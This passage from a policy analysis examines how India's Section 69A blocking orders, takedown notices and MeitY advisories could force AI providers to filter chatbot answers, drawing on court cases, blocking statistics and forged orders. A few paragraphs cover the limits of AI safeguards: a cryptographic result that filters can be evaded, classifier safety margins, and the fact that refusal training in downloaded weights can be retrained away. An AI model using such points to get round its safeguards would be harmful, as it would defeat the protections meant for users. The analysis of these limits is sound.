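Broadening the order can make the filter look more accurate without protecting anyone. If MeitY ordered the provider to stop all answers about the clash, all 200,000 would be covered. The same filter would correctly stop 190,000 answers and wrongly stop about 100,000, so about two-thirds of its stops would count as correct. But most of those 190,000 would be lawful answers that a narrower order would not have covered. Any published accuracy figure should therefore be accompanied by the terms of the order.

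### What filtering cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some language models can be built so that no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also identifies natural settings in which no such filter can tell whether an answer is harmful, even when the prompt is safe. These results mean that no practical filter can be guaranteed to work for every model and every prompt. They do not predict how often a filter would fail on ordinary questions about a border clash, and the developers' tests are a better guide to that.

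Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. To reduce the risk, it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

A blocking order would push an AI provider to block more than the order covers, because Section 69A punishes failure to comply but has no penalty for blocking too much. An internet provider can show that it has blocked every name on a list, but an AI provider cannot show that its chatbot will never make a claim in any wording. If MeitY treated each answer the filter missed as a breach, the company's safest course would be to stop all discussion of the clash. An order could reduce that pressure by requiring only reasonable measures or setting an acceptable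 error rate, although the Blocking Rules do not mention either.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost all of these methods depend on the provider running the model. A developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot add a word list or a classifier to the copies on other people's machines. It can take the files down, publish a revised version or change the licence for future downloads, but existing copies will keep working.

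Blocking a news site stops new visitors from reading an article but does not delete copies that people have already saved. Downloaded AI models pose a similar problem, but a saved article contains only what its author wrote, while a saved model can keep producing new answers about anything in its training data. It can also use information that its user supplies, including news from after its release.

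Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could train the model to refuse certain requests. Training is the only filtering measure that is distributed with the weights. The developer would have to know in advance what to suppress, so the training could not cover a border clash that happens after publication. Anyone who runs a copy can also retrain it to remove the refusals. If a company offers the public a chatbot based on published weights and counts as an intermediary, officials could still order it to filter the chatbot's answers.

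## Secrecy and the chance of challenging an order

The Indian government tells Parliament how much it blocks under Section 69A, but it rarely releases the orders. Even people whose accounts it has blocked often do not know which posts officials objected to. Chatbot users might not know that an order to filter its outputs existed.

### The yearly counts

The fullest official figures are in MeitY's *Regulation of Activities of Intermediaries and Social Media* (2023), a written answer to the upper house covering 2018 to October 2023. The later totals come from an April 2026 Indian Express report, as relayed in Madhyamam's *Centre doubles online sites’ blocking in 1 year; claims AI, deepfake*. The platform figures for 2025 are approximate because they are based on percentages in SuperKalam's *Govt's online content blocking orders double to 24,000 in a year*, a summary of the same report for exam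 candidates.

| Year | Facebook and Instagram | X | YouTube | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,934 | 224 | 161 | 480 | 2,799 |
| 2019 | 2,124 | 1,041 | 409 | 61 | 3,635 |
| 2020 | 2,990 | 2,731 | 2,175 | 1,953 | 9,849 |
| 2021 | 1,546 | 2,851 | 1,141 | 580 | 6,118 |
| 2022 | 2,109 | 3,423 | 939 | 464 | 6,935 |
| 2023, to October | 2,517 | 3,390 | 934 | 661 | 7,502 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | about 12,600 |
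| 2025 | about 6,100 | about 14,600 | about 1,200 | about 2,400 | about 24,300 |

These figures almost certainly count web addresses (URLs), although press reports call them orders. The 2023 answer explicitly counts URLs, and its totals average a little over 6,000 a year, the same number of "orders" that newspapers now give for that period. The later figures seem to use the same unit. In a July 2025 court filing, X disclosed that the government had issued about 62 emergency orders in April and May, covering 12,000 URLs and 10,500 accounts (Sharma, 2025, *Centre issued 62 takedown orders in April May*). That is nearly 200 URLs per order. At that rate, X's roughly 14,600 URLs for the year would need fewer than a hundred orders, and the approximately four thousand items before the Review Committee at each meeting would also be contained in far fewer documents.

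X's filing also suggests that a military crisis contributed to the doubling in 2025. The Pahalgam attack in Kashmir took place in April, and India struck Pakistan in May in Operation Sindoor. If the yearly total includes X's 12,000 URLs, the rest came to about 12,300, slightly less than the 2024 total. Madhyamam reports that officials attribute the rise to manipulated content and misleading posts, but the crisis probably explains at least as much of it.

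A single URL can represent very different amounts of speech. The Leaflet, a legal news site, notes that the official totals include accounts, channels, apps and whole websites. A cartoon and an account with a million followers each count once. The MP whose question produced those totals had asked for the number of directions, but the minister gave him the number of URLs. Whole websites are a small part of the total. MeitY's *Blocking of Websites* (2023) puts them at 228 in 2022.

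Some published totals conflict. The government has given both 6,096 and 6,118 for 2021. The difference matches the 22 that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting blocked that year under its own power over online news. Business Standard (2022) lists those 22 separately. Asianet Newsable's *Government blocked over 28,000 URLs in 2024* gives a headline total more than twice the Indian Express total, but its platform figures cover three years, so the headline total probably does too.

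Asianet Newsable also reports that since 2021 the government had blocked about 10,500 URLs connected with a referendum on Khalistan, the independent Sikh state that some separatists want. Such details about subject matter are rare, and these URLs may be a third of everything the government blocked up to September 2024. The subject fits the sovereignty ground well, so Krishnan's account of the section looks accurate for a large part of the total. The government released this figure without identifying any order, and it could presumably do the same for other subjects.

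In a reply under the Right to Information Act, MeitY disclosed that the committee met 39 times in 2021 and recommended blocking 6,096 URLs, or about 156 per meeting. In 2022, it met 53 times and recommended blocking 6,775, or about 128 per meeting. The Secretary approved every recommendation. The committee may have already rejected the weak requests, but the reply does not include the number it rejected.

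The public figures also omit the legal ground for each block, the share of emergency orders and the number of URLs that officials later unblocked. In March 2025, an MP asked for five years of figures and whether the government would start publishing its orders. The minister's reply, MeitY's *Blocking Websites of Magazines, Social Media and Journals* (2025), contains no figures and no commitment to publish the orders. Most of it describes the separate rules on takedown notices.

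### More ministries with the power to block

The amendment under discussion in spring 2026 would let four more ministries issue Section 69A orders, according to SuperKalam. Two of them, Home Affairs and External Affairs, sent most of the requests when blocking peaked in May 2025. At present they have to persuade an official in another ministry to issue the order. If the amendment passed, a ministry that wanted a post removed could order the removal itself. The effect would depend largely on whether its request still went through the inter-ministerial committee.

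The change would probably also make the record worse. The totals for 2021 already differ depending on whether they include one extra ministry. If five ministries issued orders, Parliament would need five sets of figures, and a company would have to check five possible senders to be sure an order was genuine.

### Rule 16 in practice

MeitY cites Rule 16 when people ask for more than totals. In the same right-to-information reply, it cited the rule when asked about the Review Committee and gave no information about the committee's meetings. It also cited an exemption in the Right to Information Act that protects India's sovereignty and security. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the committee, which is meant to catch unlawful orders, meets every two months as the Rules require.

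The best-known early dispute over Rule 16 concerned the Dowry Calculator, a satirical website run by the journalist Tanul Thakur that worked out a groom's supposed price from details such as his job and salary. The government blocked the site in 2018 without hearing him, and MeitY cited Rule 16 when he asked for the order. Thakur went to the Delhi High Court in 2019, and in May 2022 the court directed the ministry to give him a copy of the order and a hearing. The case shows that a court can require disclosure to the affected person despite Rule 16, but Thakur waited more than three years for it.

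In spring 2026 the same court handled a group of similar cases much faster. On 18 March, MeitY ordered X to block @DrNimoYadav, a satirical account with about 1.36 million followers. The next day X told the account's owner, Prateek Sharma, that it had withheld the account because of a Section 69A order, but did not give him the order. He sued, and at the first hearing on 30 March X filed a redacted copy, which he also received. Delhi High Court's *Prateek Sharma v. Union of India* (2026) does not describe what X blacked out, but the copy evidently identified the tweets, because the judge later referred to the ones "stated in the Blocking Order".

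Sharma's lawyer argued that the order met none of the grounds in Section 69A and that officials had denied him a fair hearing. She also proposed a compromise: he would delete the tweets and get his account back. On 6 April Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav adopted a similar arrangement, ordering X to restore the account at once but hide the listed tweets for the time being. He also directed the committee to hear Sharma and decide whether the tweets were lawful. The government had asked him to leave the account blocked until the committee decided.

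Sharma got his account back in under three weeks, but the judge did not decide whether the order was lawful or whether Rule 16 had justified withholding it. The relief also depended on X choosing to file the order.

A week later, in the Delhi High Court's *Sandeep Singh v. Union of India* (2026), the same judge handled a social worker's account in much the same way and cited two more recent cases like it. Singh seems to have known even less than Sharma. He offered to remove the offending material "if any", and the judge told the committee to point it out to him when he appeared before it.

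MeitY asked both men for identity documents before it would give them a hearing. Officials need some check, since otherwise a stranger could argue for someone else's account. But an anonymous satirist then has to tell the government who he is to get a hearing, and some people will prefer to lose the account.

The founder of the Cockroach Janta Party, the satirical movement whose account X withheld in May, asked the same judge for the interim arrangement that Sharma had received. Justice Kaurav refused because this time the whole account appeared objectionable, rather than particular tweets. The founder's lawyer then asked to see the blocking order. According to SFLC.in, the judge relied on Rule 16 and observed that courts do not ordinarily compel an intermediary to hand over a blocking order, though the intermediary may do so voluntarily.

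The lawyer replied that nobody can invoke confidentiality against the court itself or against the person an order affects. He pointed out that the parties to an arbitration see the papers even though arbitration is confidential. Justice Kaurav thought the argument might have merit, but he wanted to hear the government first because a ruling would have wide consequences and no court had yet settled what Rule 16 requires while an order awaits the Review Committee. He let the founder ask the committee for the order and said he would consider the question if the committee refused.

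In the 2026 cases, disclosure was largely up to the company. As worded, the rule forbids a great deal of disclosure, but X has told users that orders exist, filed one in court and published the number it received over two months.

The Supreme Court could settle the matter in a case SFLC.in filed in February 2025. SFLC.in argues that Rule 16 violates the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and personal liberty because it stops a company from explaining a block to the person affected, who then has no reasoned order to take to court. In March 2025 two judges gave a preliminary view that officials should notify the author if they can identify one, and otherwise only the platform (Anand, 2025, *No takedowns without creator's response*). This conflicts with the Karnataka High Court's 2023 ruling that notice to Twitter was enough. But the judges' view was only a remark at a hearing, and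 the case was still pending in mid-2026.

### The security justification

The government defends the secrecy of blocking orders by saying that they concern national security, as an official repeated in December 2026. It also says that Rule 16 does not prevent anyone from going to court. The minister gave this answer in 2023 when an MP asked whether blocked websites would get a right of appeal, and added that the Supreme Court had upheld the Blocking Rules in *Shreya Singhal*.

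The second argument is formally correct, but people can't sue over an order they don't know about, and they can't argue well against it without knowing the reasons for it. Thakur, Sharma and Singh all reached the court because they could see that something they owned had disappeared.

The security argument is sound for some orders, such as one against accounts run by a foreign intelligence service. It is weaker for public-order cases. In the Telegram case, the court described the fraudsters' methods and the government's reasons in a public judgment two days before the examination. The argument is weaker still for withholding an order from a post's author, who already knows what the post says. A redacted copy would usually protect whatever remains secret, and the Delhi High Court's judgment in Sharma's case does not record the government complaining that X's copy did any damage.

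### More openness for takedown notices

Section 69A orders have stayed confidential, while the rules for takedown notices have moved toward disclosure. On 21 August 2026 Meta blocked the Facebook page of Haryana 24 News Network in India after a district police chief sent it a notice. The network had received no warning and no copy of the notice. The state government told the Punjab and Haryana High Court that one of the network's directors faced an extortion case and had used the page to intimidate the victim and witnesses.

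On 5 October, Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya set the notice aside and ordered the page restored within 24 hours. Under the 2021 IT Rules, only a specially authorised officer of at least Deputy Inspector General rank can send such notices, and the district chief ranked below that. Mehta's *Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders* (2026) reports that the judge called it "sheer highhandedness". He also held that the authorities must give affected users a copy of any notice they send to a platform. LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026) reports that they must do so immediately.

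The first holding is a good argument for the second. The defect was the sender's rank, which anyone with the notice could check. The news company had every reason to check but couldn't without the notice, which Meta had and complied with anyway.

Two months later, MeitY's advisory asked platforms to share takedown notices with the users concerned, including the action taken and the alleged violation, Hindustan Times reports. The advisory could affect many people, since central and state agencies sent about 195,000 such notices in five months, according to The News Minute's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*.

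Neither the ruling nor the advisory covers blocking orders. The odd result is that a user can see a notice from the local police but not an order from the central government. This could also affect which power officials choose, because an agency that wants to remove a post without explaining itself to the author now has a reason to seek a Section 69A order, if it can fit the post under a listed ground.

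### Blocks based on forged court orders

On 19 July 2026, someone calling himself an advocate, Aryan Chaudhary, emailed the Department of Telecommunications what looked like a Rajasthan High Court order. Two days later the department told internet providers to block the 34 betting websites listed in the order. In August a second supposed lawyer sent an order in the name of an Allahabad High Court judge, and on 2 September the department told providers to block 95 more.

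Both orders were fake. Reuters found that neither appeared in the courts' online records, according to Daily Pioneer's *India blocked 129 betting sites on two forged high court orders* (2026). The Allahabad document had a seal and a QR code of the kind courts use to prove authenticity, but the code opened an unrelated page showing only a case number. An official could have discovered this by scanning the code with a phone. The department's published correspondence shows staff discussing the complaints internally and asking for a report on the action taken. The internet providers complied. Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Issued 129 Website Takedown Directions Based On Fake HC Orders* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that the findings led to at least one police investigation.

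On 13 November the department told providers to unblock the 95 sites but did not mention the other 34. Gambling is illegal in India, so few people will miss these sites, but one official warned that the same trick would work against legitimate ones. The department said it had faced a dilemma because ignoring a real court order could put its secretary in contempt. The government is now considering a system for verifying court orders, according to Free Press Journal's *India Plans Court Order Verification Mechanism After 129 Betting Websites Were Blocked* (2026).

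These directions came from the telecommunications department and do not seem to have gone through MeitY's committee. An ordinary Section 69A request would be harder to forge because it has to come from a known nodal officer and pass review by several ministries. But under Rule 10 of the Blocking Rules, a court order skips the committee, so the Designated Officer's check of the certified copy may be the only safeguard against a forged order.

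Secrecy would have made the forgeries much harder to find. Both documents were still on the department's website when Reuters published its report in November, so anyone could compare them with the courts' records. Even so, the forgeries were not exposed until almost four months after the first block. If officials had filed the same documents in a confidential register, the owners of the betting sites would have had nothing to check, and most would not have wanted to approach the police.

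In a second case that November, X did not comply with forged notices, sent in the name of the Delhi Police, that demanded it block the accounts of the Internet Freedom Foundation and SFLC.in. Both groups had seen the notices and had a motive to test them. *Imposter misused Delhi Police name to get IFF, SFLC handles blocked* (Jha, 2026) reports that SFLC.in tried to confirm the notices, but its messages to the email addresses in them bounced. X told the Delhi High Court that the notices were fake and that it had blocked neither account, and the police opened a case, according to Rediff's *Delhi Police Files FIR For Impersonation, Forgery In X Account Blocking Bid* (2026).

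An AI provider that received a forged order to suppress an answer could still ask the Designated Officer, whose appointment the government announces in its official gazette, whether the order was genuine. But if the provider did not ask, probably nobody else would.

### What disappears with a suppressed answer

The people in these cases had several things that a chatbot's users would usually lack:

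| What a challenger needs | Blocked post or account | Suppressed chatbot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who notices | The author, and often followers | Perhaps nobody |
| An address to point to | Yes | Usually not |
| A sign of government involvement | Often a message from the platform | Only if the provider adds one |
| The original material | The author has it | The model may never have written it |
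| A copy of the order | Sometimes, from the platform | The provider has it, but users may not know to ask |

What users see depends on how the provider carries out the order. A filter that cuts off an answer halfway is conspicuous, which is why people quickly noticed that ChatGPT would not print the name David Mayer. The effect of an instruction to the model could be much harder to notice. For example, a chatbot asked about a recent border clash might fluently summarize the government's statement and leave out reports of a lost outpost. The user would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

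Users may attribute even an outright refusal to company policy rather than to the government. The provider could tell them that an Indian legal order prevented it from answering. X did roughly this when it told Sharma that MeitY had issued an order under Section 69A, so current practice seems to allow it.

Officials would have a better reason to object to notices in chatbot replies than to notices on blocked posts. A notice on a withheld account reveals very little about the material. But if a chatbot replied that a government order prevented it from saying whether India had lost an outpost, many readers would conclude that India had. A vaguer notice, referring only to "some information about recent events", would reduce that risk while still letting users know to look elsewhere. It would also give a potential challenger something to show a judge.

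### Who could sue

The provider is in the best position to challenge an order, because it has the order. X and Telegram both took the government to court over Section 69A. A foreign company cannot claim the free-speech right in Article 19, which belongs to citizens, but it can argue that an order exceeds the statute or is arbitrary. The main obstacle for an AI company is likely to be a lack of commercial reason to sue. X had users complaining about lost accounts, and Telegram had lost its whole Indian audience. An AI company told to suppress one claim about a border clash would lose almost no business by complying, and a lawsuit would annoy a government that could block its whole service.

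A user could also sue, because Indian courts have held that free speech includes a right to receive information. A researcher in Delhi, for example, would first have to show that the state was responsible for withholding an answer from her. A judge could order the government to confirm or deny its role, and could read any order in private, but a single chatbot refusal is unlikely to persuade a judge to do either. Even the Cockroach Janta Party's founder, who knew that an order existed, did not get to see it at his first hearing.

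News publishers may have a stronger claim. If a provider complied with an order by removing a newspaper's reports from its chatbot's search results in India, the newspaper would be the originator of the affected material and could rely on the Supreme Court's reading of Rule 8. It might also notice the removal, since visits from the chatbot's Indian users would drop. IndiaMART found out that ChatGPT was leaving out its links, although OpenAI had made that decision itself. A business that runs its own chatbot on another company's model could notice filtering when its customers complained about refusals it had not programmed.

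A campaign group can bring a public-interest case even if it has not been harmed itself, as SFLC.in is doing against the Blocking Rules. Such a case can challenge the rules in general, but the group cannot ask a court to strike down a particular order it does not know about.

Delay is a serious problem for all of these challengers except the provider. An answer about a clash matters most soon after it happens. By the time someone had noticed the gap, gathered evidence and obtained a hearing, the order could have served its purpose.

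### Comparing answers from different places

Outsiders could look for suppression by asking an AI service the same questions from different countries and comparing the answers. Researchers have used related methods to test Chinese models for political censorship. To look for an Indian order, testers would ask the questions from India and several other countries on the same day, start a new conversation each time, and save the full text. They would repeat each question many times because a model can answer the same question differently.

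Suppose testers ask about the lost outpost 50 times from Delhi and 50 times from London. If the service refuses 40 times in Delhi and 5 times in London, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If it refuses 8 times in Delhi and 5 in London, the gap is 6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of attempts in each city. Here it is about 6.7 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Testers also have to allow for the number of questions they try. With 1,000 questions and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would seem to differ between the cities even if no filter existed.

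Comparing how answers change over time in India and elsewhere helps testers distinguish an Indian order from a general change in the model. If refusals rise from 10% to 70% in Delhi after the clash but only from 10% to 15% in London, a new model version might explain 5 points of Delhi's 60-point rise but probably not the other 55. This comparison requires answers from before the order, so testers would have to ask about many sensitive subjects routinely, without knowing which would later matter.

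Differences between a model's answers in Hindi and English are harder to interpret, because they can arise without any order. The training data may contain less information in Hindi, or come from different newspapers. Testers can partly separate the effects of language and location by asking in Hindi from London and in English from Delhi. If the model refuses only in Delhi, even when asked in English, a country-specific filter is likely. If it refuses only in Hindi, including in London, the cause could be the training data or a list of blocked words written only in Hindi.

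| What testers find | How well it fits an Indian order | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only in India, starting on one date | Well | A takedown notice, or the company's own caution |
| Refusals everywhere, starting on one date | Possible, if the provider changed the model itself | A new model or a new global policy |
| Refusals only in Hindi | Weakly | Differences in training |
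| One newspaper missing from Indian search results | Fairly well | The newspaper blocked the AI company's software |
| No difference | Possible, if testers asked the wrong questions | No order |

The last row describes the biggest limitation. Researchers who study web blocking can work through a list of sites, but no equivalent list exists for questions to an AI, and an order about a single claim might affect only a few phrasings. A provider may also judge location from a phone number or payment card, not just the IP address, in which case a tester abroad using a VPN to appear to be in India would still get the foreign answer.

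Even a perfect comparison would show only that answers differ, not why. Journalists could still ask the company about a strong result, and an MP could raise it in Parliament. It might also persuade a judge to ask the government whether an order exists.

### What AI companies publish

Technology companies' transparency reports, which count government demands, could answer the question more directly, but at least up to 2025 they did not. The regular reports from OpenAI and Anthropic counted government requests for users' data, not demands to withhold answers. Google and Microsoft also counted government requests to remove content, but they had designed those reports for services such as web search. X had published figures on legal demands to remove posts, while xAI does not appear to have published any for Grok's answers. None of these companies seems to have had a separate category for government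 demands to restrict what an AI model tells its users.

If a company's report has no category for government demands to filter AI outputs, readers can't assume the company received none. A company that has received no such demands would lose nothing by saying so, and if it later stopped saying so, readers would have reason to suspect it had received one. A company that has received some could publish the number by country, along with the legal power the government used and whether the restriction applied only in that country. X's court filing shows that a company can reveal how many Section 69A orders it has received without revealing what they cover.

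### Whether any such order exists

There appears to be no publicly known Section 69A order requiring an AI provider to suppress its model's answers. Officials use the section against AI-generated material that people post on social media, and they cite such material to explain the rise in blocking. SuperKalam lists xAI among the companies represented at the committee's meetings. But xAI owns X, which is by far the most frequent target of blocking, so its attendance isn't evidence of orders covering Grok.

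If MeitY had ordered a company to filter AI outputs, the public record would probably not show it. The official table would count an order against a stand-alone chatbot under "Others", which made up about a tenth of the 2025 total. An order about a claim might have no URL, so the table might not include it. MeitY would cite Rule 16 to refuse a right-to-information request.

The lack of any public report is some evidence that no order exists, because a large AI company might well resist the first one, given the doubts about whether it is an intermediary, and employees sometimes leak. But the evidence is weak. If such an order had a one-in-five chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should reduce the odds that one exists by only a fifth.

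## Takedown notices and safe-harbour conditions as a second route

A government that cannot order an AI provider to suppress an answer can still make the provider's legal protection depend on suppressing it. India already does this to social networks through the safe-harbour conditions in Section 79, and officials use those conditions far more often than they issue blocking orders. *Cybercrime crackdown* (Ranjan, 2026) reports that officials sent platforms about 298,000 URLs for removal from March to July 2026. The monthly rate was roughly thirty times that of blocking under Section 69A in 2025.

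### How a takedown notice works

Under Section 79(3)(b), an intermediary loses its immunity if the government tells it that material on its systems is unlawful and it fails to remove the material quickly. The provision does not order anyone to remove material.

In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court narrowed the provision so that a company has to act only when it receives a court order or a government notification. The order or notification must concern one of the purposes for which Article 19 allows limits on speech. Those purposes include defamation, decency and contempt of court, which are not grounds for a blocking order.

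The working details are in Rule 3(1)(d) of the 2021 IT Rules. A notice normally goes through these steps:

1. An authorised officer decides that a post breaks a law. The government gave central and state agencies, including the police, this role in 2023, according to Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*.
2. The officer writes a notice that gives reasons and identifies the post.
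3. The officer sends it to the company, usually through Sahyog, which the Home Ministry launched in 2024.
4. The company has three hours to remove the post or disable access to it. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of questions and answers, gives the example of a notice that arrives at 11 a.m. and requires action by 2 p.m.
5. If the company refuses, it loses safe harbour for that post, so anyone who sues or prosecutes over it can pursue the company as well as the author.
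6. If the company complies and runs a large social network, it must also find and block exact copies of the post. Rule 4(4) made this compulsory in February 2026, having previously asked companies only to "endeavour" to use automated tools.

No committee examines a takedown notice before it goes out, and nobody has to hear the author. In November 2025 the government added some safeguards, which Digital India, a government programme, says make removals transparent, proportionate and accountable. Notices must now give reasons, a senior official must review them every month, and police notices must come from an officer of at least Deputy Inspector General rank.

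Police forces have not always followed the rule on rank. The journalist Sachin Gupta told Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that inspectors, who are well below the required rank, had sent X two notices about his posts. One of the posts showed a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. When Gupta contacted senior officers in both districts, they said they knew nothing about the notices. In October 2026, a High Court set aside another notice because the officer who issued it was also too junior.

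### X Corp's challenge

X refused to join the Sahyog portal and took the government to the Karnataka High Court in 2025. According to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal*, X argued that Section 79 only protects companies from liability, and that officials had used it to build "a parallel mechanism" for blocking without the safeguards of Section 69A. X also asked the court to protect its staff from coercion over the company's refusal to join.

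Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* lists his thirteen findings. He called Sahyog "an instrument of public good" and held that Section 79(3)(b) and Rule 3(1)(d) authorise it. He found that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on Article 19, and that the reasoning in *Shreya Singhal* did not apply to this dispute. He also criticised X for obeying the Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law, while resisting similar demands in India.

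Much of this does not answer X's main argument, which was about what the statute allows and did not depend on a right to free speech. The treatment of *Shreya Singhal* is also doubtful, because the Supreme Court was interpreting Section 79(3)(b) itself, whereas the government has since changed only the rules made under it. The American law covers intimate images published without consent, a much smaller category than unlawful content in general.

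The government has a good argument that an official needs no special power to tell a company that something on its site is illegal, and that Parliament decided what should follow if the company does nothing. It is less clear whether this still describes a system with a national portal, a three-hour deadline and a duty to hunt for copies. X's fear that notices would displace blocking orders has not come true so far, since the number of URLs blocked under Section 69A nearly doubled in 2025.

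X and DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, appealed to a larger bench of the same court. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani had brought similar cases in Bombay. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court halted all four cases at the government's request while it considered whether to hear them itself, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay court adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. There appears to be no public report of a Supreme Court decision on whether to transfer the cases, so the 2025 ruling stands for now.

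Meanwhile, X remains under pressure to join Sahyog. In August it asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction requiring it to connect, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

The stay does not cover two newer cases in Delhi challenging the duty to block copies. LiveLaw brought one after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court hearings. Manu Jain, an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the opposition Congress party's youth wing, filed the other on 25 November. Meta opposed his petition on 3 December, and the court adjourned it until 18 January.

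### What the totals count

Published figures for takedowns in India range from thousands to millions, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29,118 | January–June 2025 | Indian government requests to X to remove content |
| About 195,000 | March–July 2026 | Takedown notices to all platforms |
| About 298,000 | March–July 2026 | URLs that agencies sent for removal |
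| About 244,000 | March–July 2026 | The share of those URLs that came from state authorities |
| 4,006 | January–June 2026 | Indian government removal requests to Google |
| 5.44 million | January–June 2026 | Facebook and Instagram items that Meta restricted in India |

Some reports give 244,000 as the national total, as does the headline of *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026), but the official note gives that figure for the states alone. The Home Ministry's cybercrime centre sent about 51,000 more, which leaves about 3,000 for all other central agencies combined.

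The figures of 195,000 and 298,000 probably describe the same notices, with an average of about one and a half URLs in each. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, compares "nearly 200,000 removal orders" in those five months with 2,300 in the year to October 2025. The 2,300 figure can hardly include every request, since X alone counted 29,118 in half of that year. It more likely covers only requests that agencies sent through Sahyog. If so, part of the increase came from agencies moving to the portal from email and other channels.

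Meta's total is much larger than the others because it includes posts that no official identified. It rose about 131-fold in six months, from about 41,400 items in the second half of 2025. *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* (Zahra H, 2026) reports that Meta attributed most of the restrictions to automated compliance and said individual orders did not rise to match.

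The other figures support Meta on this point. Even if every URL that agencies sent to any platform had pointed to a Meta post, Meta would have restricted about eighteen items per URL. Google's count of government requests rose by only 61% over the same half-year, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026). This comparison is rough because a single request to Google can cover many items.

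Critics doubt Meta's claim that the copies are "100% identical". Jain's petition lists posts that Meta made unavailable in India between late September and late November, including birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes. According to the petition, all of them carried the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. Meta's system may match pictures and ignore the text around them, in which case it would treat a birthday greeting as a copy of an unlawful post that used the same photograph. Meta has restored some of the posts and says it is still refining the system.

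The government and SFLC.in also disagree about what officials are trying to remove. The government says that most takedowns in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material, and offences against women and children. Surya and Usmani report that SFLC.in found most of the material platforms removed after the 2026 youth protests was political. Both could be right, because SFLC.in examined one particular episode. Meta's total of 5.44 million also stops at the end of June, before the Congress posts disappeared, so those posts are weak evidence of what that total includes.

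The main lesson from Meta for AI is that a legal duty can multiply removals. Finding exact copies is one of the easiest tasks a government could give a filter, and much easier than catching a claim that a chatbot has reworded.

### Advisories to AI companies

MeitY's best-known attempt to influence AI outputs began in February 2024, when a user posted a reply in which Google's chatbot Gemini said that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, wrote on X that the reply broke the IT Rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said it had acted quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

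In an advisory on 1 March 2024, MeitY asked platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable. It also asked them to label such models as fallible, and to make sure their AI tools did not produce unlawful content, show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Platforms had fifteen days to report what they had done.

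Start-ups and lawyers objected that nothing in the IT Act requires a permit to release software. MeitY had relied on the due-diligence duties in the IT Rules, which apply only to intermediaries and do not mention permission. Chandrasekhar replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. He also called the permission process a kind of insurance against consumer lawsuits, although companies can normally choose whether to buy insurance.

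MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the fifteen-day report, but kept the labels and the request that models not produce unlawful or biased content or threaten elections. Most of the criticism had concerned the permission requirement, but the provisions that remained have more to do with output filtering.

Google had meanwhile announced on 12 March that Gemini would no longer answer many questions about elections in India, which it described as a precaution. It introduced similar limits in other countries that were voting that year, so pressure from Indian ministers was probably not the only reason. An Indian user who asked Gemini about a candidate that spring could get a refusal even though no official had publicly ordered one.

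The ministry still uses advisories in this way. On 10 October 2026, during protests in Delhi, it asked Meta to check that its recommendation algorithms did not cause "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". The advisory concerned the overall mix of posts that users see. A takedown notice cannot easily address that mix because a notice has to identify particular material. A similar request to an AI provider could cover how a chatbot generally treats a subject.

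MeitY has also proposed a rule that would make its advisories binding by adding compliance with them to an intermediary's due diligence, so a company that ignored one would risk losing its safe harbour. It is unclear whether the rule is in force. IndiaLaw LLP's *Tightening the Safe Harbour* describes the Second Amendment Rules of 2026, which seem to contain it, as already promulgated. But in its December 2026 advisory, MeitY only asked platforms to tell users about takedown notices, which suggests that the rule was still a draft or that the ministry was not relying on it.

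The rule requiring companies to follow advisories would be open to challenge, whatever its status. Section 79 lets the government "prescribe" guidelines for intermediaries, which under the Act means making rules and laying them before Parliament. The government could answer that the rule is itself prescribed. If a court accepted this, MeitY could add new conditions by letter. During a border clash, for example, it could tell AI providers not to repeat unverified military claims, without going through a committee or citing any of the grounds listed in Section 69A.

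### The Grok notice

MeitY also relied on safe harbour when people used Grok to make sexualised images at the end of 2025. On 29 December it sent social media companies a general advisory about obscene and unlawful content. On 2 January 2026 it wrote to X, giving the company 72 hours to report on the steps it was taking. Deshpande and Anam point out that the ministry opened no separate investigation of Grok as an AI system.

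In the letter, MeitY nevertheless told X to review how Grok processes prompts, generates output and handles images, and to examine its safety guardrails. It warned that X could lose safe harbour if it did not comply. This differed from a takedown notice, which would have named existing images, because the ministry wanted X to stop Grok from making new ones.

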